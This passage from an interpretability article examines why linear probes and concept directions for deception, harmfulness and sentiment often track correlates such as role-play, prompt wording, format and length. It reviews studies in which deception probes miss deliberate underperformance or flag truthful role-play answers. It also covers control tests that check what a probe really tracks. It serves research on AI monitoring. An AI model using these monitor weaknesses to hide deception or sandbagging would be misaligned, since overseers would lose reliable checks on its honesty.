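| Honest answer, no role | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Honest answer in a role | (0, 3) | 2.85 |
| Lie, no role | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

The scores perfectly separate the first two rows, which are the kinds of text in the contrast set. The last two rows are in the wrong order, because text in which a friendly pirate tells the truth scores nine times as high as a plain lie.

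Collecting equal numbers of all four kinds of text fixes this, because the role-play coordinate cancels and the difference is (1, 0). Partial balance is not enough. If 90% of the deceptive examples and 10% of the honest ones are role-play, the difference is (1, 2.4), and role-play still dominates. Topic, format, particular words and text length can all enter a direction in this way. For example, Said and colleagues' "sentiment" direction nearly coincided with a direction for sentence length.

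### What deception probes respond to

Researchers often call a classifier trained on hidden states a *probe*. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a well-known probe for deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training, which largely reuses the honesty contrast from *Representation Engineering*. The same factual statement appears as the model's reply after an honest instruction and after a deceptive one, and a linear classifier learns to tell from each reply token's hidden state which instruction came before. The training leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

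Because the replies are identical, only the instruction predicts the label, and it does so perfectly. In half the training examples, ordinary tokens such as "The" and "blue" count as deceptive, so the probe never learns to pick out the false word in a lie. A red token in a heat map therefore means that the hidden state resembles those that follow an instruction to deceive.

Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on new settings, including concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests, but sometimes fired on completely honest responses. Their own version, trained with the same pair of instructions on Gemma 2 9B, had an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset of explicitly requested lies, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they have learned. The choice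 of model may explain part of the difference from the original results.

Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the hidden states contained enough information to separate the examples. But a probe trained and tested on one dataset can use any other difference between that dataset's honest and deceptive answers as well.

Many of the false alarms were on fiction. Another came from a scenario in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson ordered to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe marked the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may score truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

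They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. They conclude that such probes detect an intent to deceive. The result is equally consistent with each probe learning whatever distinguishes its two instructions, because different wordings introduce different correlates.

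### Texts in which the concept and its correlate come apart

To find out which of two correlated things a score tracks, a researcher needs texts that have one without the other. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) created such texts through role-play. They asked three models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. After a language model and a human checked the responses, the researchers had 8,916 from 15 characters.

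In this dataset the prompt alone gives away the label, because all the true answers follow the assistant prompt and all the false ones follow a character prompt. They therefore placed both answers after the character prompt and scored them again. Three further datasets reverse other common correlations:

- Worked examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one.
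- The prompt gives a character a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling her to express it.
- The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the false answer has them. For 7 + 6, the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for several linear probes in Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe is meant to score true answers higher than false ones, so a value near 0 means it reliably ranks the false answers higher.

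| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | False answer more likely | Character believes it | False answer obeys the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or not (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (*Representation Engineering*) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
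| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All seven probes look usable when tested with separate prompts, but two fall below chance with the same prompt. The performance of the probe trained on different replies to one prompt barely changes, as one would expect if the others had partly learned to recognise prompts. However, this probe does worst of all in the last column. In its training data, the true reply repeats information from the system prompt and the false one contradicts it, so the probe may have learned to detect agreement with the prompt.

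The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include prompts that order the model to give the wrong answer, and in those prompts an obedient answer is a false one. Its perfect scores on the three special datasets are therefore unsurprising, as they say. The 0.976 is better evidence, since the characters were not in the probe's training data.

These numbers depend on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say. If lying instead means saying what the speaker believes to be false, a flat-earther character who calls the Earth flat isn't lying, and a probe that tracks the character's beliefs isn't wrong. A researcher has to choose a definition before deciding that a score has failed.

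A score can pass every test and still track a correlate that nobody tested for. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special datasets, but its AUROC with the same character prompt was 0.171.

### New datasets, new wording and a word-count classifier

Testing a probe on data from another source can expose a correlate that nobody had guessed in advance. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* with probes that use the last token's hidden state to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from their training datasets. But a probe for Llama-3.1-70B, trained on a set called ForbiddenQuestions against harmless instructions, recognised only 0.5% and 0.4% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

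The probe did far worse than guessing, so it must have been using a cue that predicted the wrong label. Format is a likely candidate. If the harmful training examples are questions and the harmless ones are commands, a probe that relies on format will classify a harmful command as harmless.

To test this idea, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it reword the harmless versions. The table shows the percentage of requests that the probes classified correctly on AdvBench, one of the collections of harmful requests.

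| | Harmful originals | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes classified about three quarters of the bread-type requests as harmful, and far fewer once the structure changed, so structure matters. But a probe that classified every reworded text as harmless would also do well in the last column, so a complete test would reword the harmful originals in the same way. Particular words matter too, since the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

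Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur. Its accuracy on the original datasets was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. This comparison takes little compute, and every study of a concept direction should include it. If counting words does nearly as well as reading hidden states, we can't tell from that dataset whether the hidden states contributed anything more. The probe isn't necessarily counting words, though, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

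Training on more varied data can fix this kind of failure. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested deception probes under eight changes of writing style. Probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean data were fragile, but after training on varied styles, they had average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen, in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. Kumar concludes that the narrow training data caused the fragility. But a probe trained on many styles can still confuse deception with role-play if every style contains the same imbalance.

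### Control tasks

An older worry is that a flexible enough classifier can learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with classifiers that predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a classifier could do well only by memorising the labels. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus the accuracy on the control task.

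| | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible classifier gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random control task, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

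A newer control tests for a specific correlate, position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched in elsewhere. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other. Probes trained on the original labels beat those trained on the shuffled ones in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

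The same method works for text length, topic or role-play, if the researcher shuffles labels only among texts that match on the suspected correlate. In the opening example, all the role-play texts are deceptive and all the others are honest, so shuffling within each group would change nothing and the selectivity would be zero, which would expose the problem. Hewitt and Liang's original control would not detect this problem, because recognising role-play doesn't require memorising random labels.

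### A test against outside labels

Hazenoot and colleagues tested their concept scores on labels that other researchers had produced for another purpose. The labels covered three topics in financial texts: environmental, social and governance (ESG). For each topic, three expert annotators had labelled whether each of 2,000 English sentences from company reports and news dealt with it. A quarter of the sentences had been chosen because they contained a topic keyword, whether or not they were relevant. A sentence about a green traffic light could be a negative example, which makes keyword matching less reliable.

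Hazenoot and colleagues compared their last-token cosine scores with linear probes, a word-count classifier and the model's yes-or-no answer. The table shows AUROCs, with ranges over four models.

| | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, best single vector | 0.962–0.984 | 0.907–0.943 | 0.811–0.877 |
| Cosine, mean of five vectors | 0.912–0.983 | 0.841–0.922 | 0.847–0.881 |
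| Linear probe | 0.982–0.985 | 0.972–0.976 | 0.909–0.913 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.894 |
| Model's own answer | 0.969–0.980 | 0.860–0.937 | 0.830–0.861 |

Here "best single vector" means the one that the extraction method ranked first. The cosines agree well with the experts on environmental content. On governance, every version did worse than a classifier that counts words and word pairs, and on social content none did better than it. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on 1,600 sentences at a time, while the concept vectors were learned from 1,000. Even so, agreement with human labels is not by itself evidence that a cosine measures more than vocabulary.

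The linear probes are more convincing. They beat the word-count classifier on all three topics, although the best probe was only 0.8 points more accurate on governance. With the same 1,000 training sentences, they also beat the first concept vector in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by 4.3 points on average. A general-purpose embedding model did about as well as the probes, with AUROCs of 0.981, 0.977 and 0.918.

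Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside a fixed prompt about the topic. The concept vectors' accuracy changed by 7 to 9 points across seven versions of the governance prompt, and versions that defined the topic worked best. The score therefore reflects how the model processes the sentence after a prompt about governance, and the same direction may behave differently on text without such a prompt.

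They also checked whether scores track the amount of a concept by assembling ten-sentence paragraphs with a known number of relevant sentences and measuring the rank correlation between that number and the score. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for a linear probe on the mean hidden state and 0.41 to 0.83 for the five-vector cosine. This is encouraging, but a count of topical words should also rise with the number of relevant sentences. The human labels apply to whole sentences, so these results can't establish which words should be red.

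### The best direction for reading

A score may track the concept and still say little about what the model does with it. Part of the reason is mathematical. The direction that best separates two groups of hidden states usually isn't the one that joins their averages. If the groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best separating direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the two averages and Σ is the *within-class covariance*, the covariance matrix for texts with the same label.

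Suppose the first of two coordinates is 2 higher when joy is present. Sentence length adds the same amount to both coordinates, with a variance of 4, and each coordinate also has independent noise with a variance of 0.5. Each coordinate then has a within-class variance of 4.5, and their covariance is 4. The difference of means is (2, 0), and multiplying it by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix gives a direction proportional to (9, −8). Subtracting the second coordinate in this way cancels most of the effect of sentence length on the first, which raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.93.

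The second coordinate carries no information about joy, yet it gets almost as much weight as the first. Steering along (9, −8) would change the model's representation of sentence length nearly as much as its representation of joy. In a heat map, if the second coordinate drops by 2 at some token while the first stays the same, the score rises by 1.33, almost as much as the 1.49 that joy adds.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between these two extremes:

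w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), scaled to length one

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ fully accounts for the covariance, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They compared steering at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could appear better merely because it disrupted the model more.

The best reading direction differed from the best steering direction in all six main combinations of three models and two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment). Reading worked best with a small λ, close to the average within-class variance. The difference of means had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best directions. Steering worked best with a direction much closer to the difference of means. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the criterion would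 also have counted a tie as fitting the pattern. It also held in all six main combinations when the texts for reading and steering matched.

The size of the difference depends on the concept. For truthfulness, a direction near the reading optimum changed the model's preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best reading direction steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered better than either. With matched texts, that advantage disappeared in two of the three models. The evidence covers three models, and all the truthfulness results come from one dataset, TruthfulQA.

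### Removing a direction

A direction can be tested by adding more of it to the hidden states, which is steering, or by removing it. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 forum study, did both in Llama-2-7b-chat. It tested the utility of everyday scenarios, the concept *Representation Engineering* had used to compare methods. The direction from a classifier, here logistic regression, again read the concept best but steered poorly, at least in later layers. Removing that direction barely affected a new classifier's ability to recover the concept, while removing the difference of means destroyed most of that ability.

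The study suggests that logistic regression exploits spurious correlations. This is possible, but poor steering does not prove it. The sentence-length example shows that a direction can also detect a concept well and steer badly because it cancels noise.

In 2026, an independent researcher posted a test on a forum that removed directions for refusal and sycophancy during generation. In Gemma-2, removing the plain difference-of-means direction for refusal made refusals 3 percentage points more common. The researcher then took out the main axis along which texts with the same label varied, rescaled what was left and estimated the direction again. Removing the new direction made refusals 17 points less common. The researcher suggests that the original direction mostly tracked something correlated with refusal, such as formality or sentence length. In Llama-3, the same treatment made the refusal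 direction slightly less effective. This is a single informal study of four model families and two behaviours, and the researcher used the same results to choose the rule for when to apply the treatment.

### What the model uses at a particular token

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show how much a concept score can diverge from the model's next-word prediction. In their example, a harassment report quotes toxic text in a neutral sentence, and the model may correctly predict "removed" as the next word. They replaced parts of Gemma-2-2B with a network that breaks each layer's computation into many small features, and traced which features contributed to the toxicity score and which to the next-token prediction.

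| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those that matter only for the score | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those that matter only for the next token | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those that matter for both | 36.5 | 38% |

The middle rows show that the score can fall by more than half without changing the next token. This partly follows from the test's design, because Palit and colleagues had set aside the features that affect both the score and the next token. Removing those features lowered the score and often changed the token. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the score-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of cases. The next token is also a narrow measure, since the model might use a representation of toxicity several words later.

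Successful steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but not whether the component already present at a given token had any effect. Steering usually changes the hidden states at many tokens at once, often by more than the concept would in ordinary text.

An experiment on that token would have to change only that component. Suppose a model playing a company spokesperson answers "No" to a question whose true answer is "Yes", and the last token before the answer scores high for deception. The researcher finds a matching prompt that leads to an honest answer, takes the hidden state h₀ at the same position, and replaces the original state h with

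h′ = h − (h · v − h₀ · v)v

This sets the token's projection on v to its value in the honest prompt and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If the model was using that component to lie, "Yes" should become more likely. Making the reverse change in the honest prompt should make "No" more likely. Equal-sized changes along directions for unrelated concepts should have neither effect, and over many tokens the effect should grow with the change in the score. Naihin and Stambler's removal test was similar, but it counted any change in the next-token predictions, including changes unrelated to the concept.

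If the replacement has no effect, the model may still be using the concept, because other tokens can hold copies of it and later layers can restore what the researcher removed. Making the replacement at every high-scoring token at once would test the first possibility. The researcher should also make the same change in an honest reply from a fictional pirate. If the pirate keeps telling the truth but stops talking like a pirate, the direction encoded role-play.
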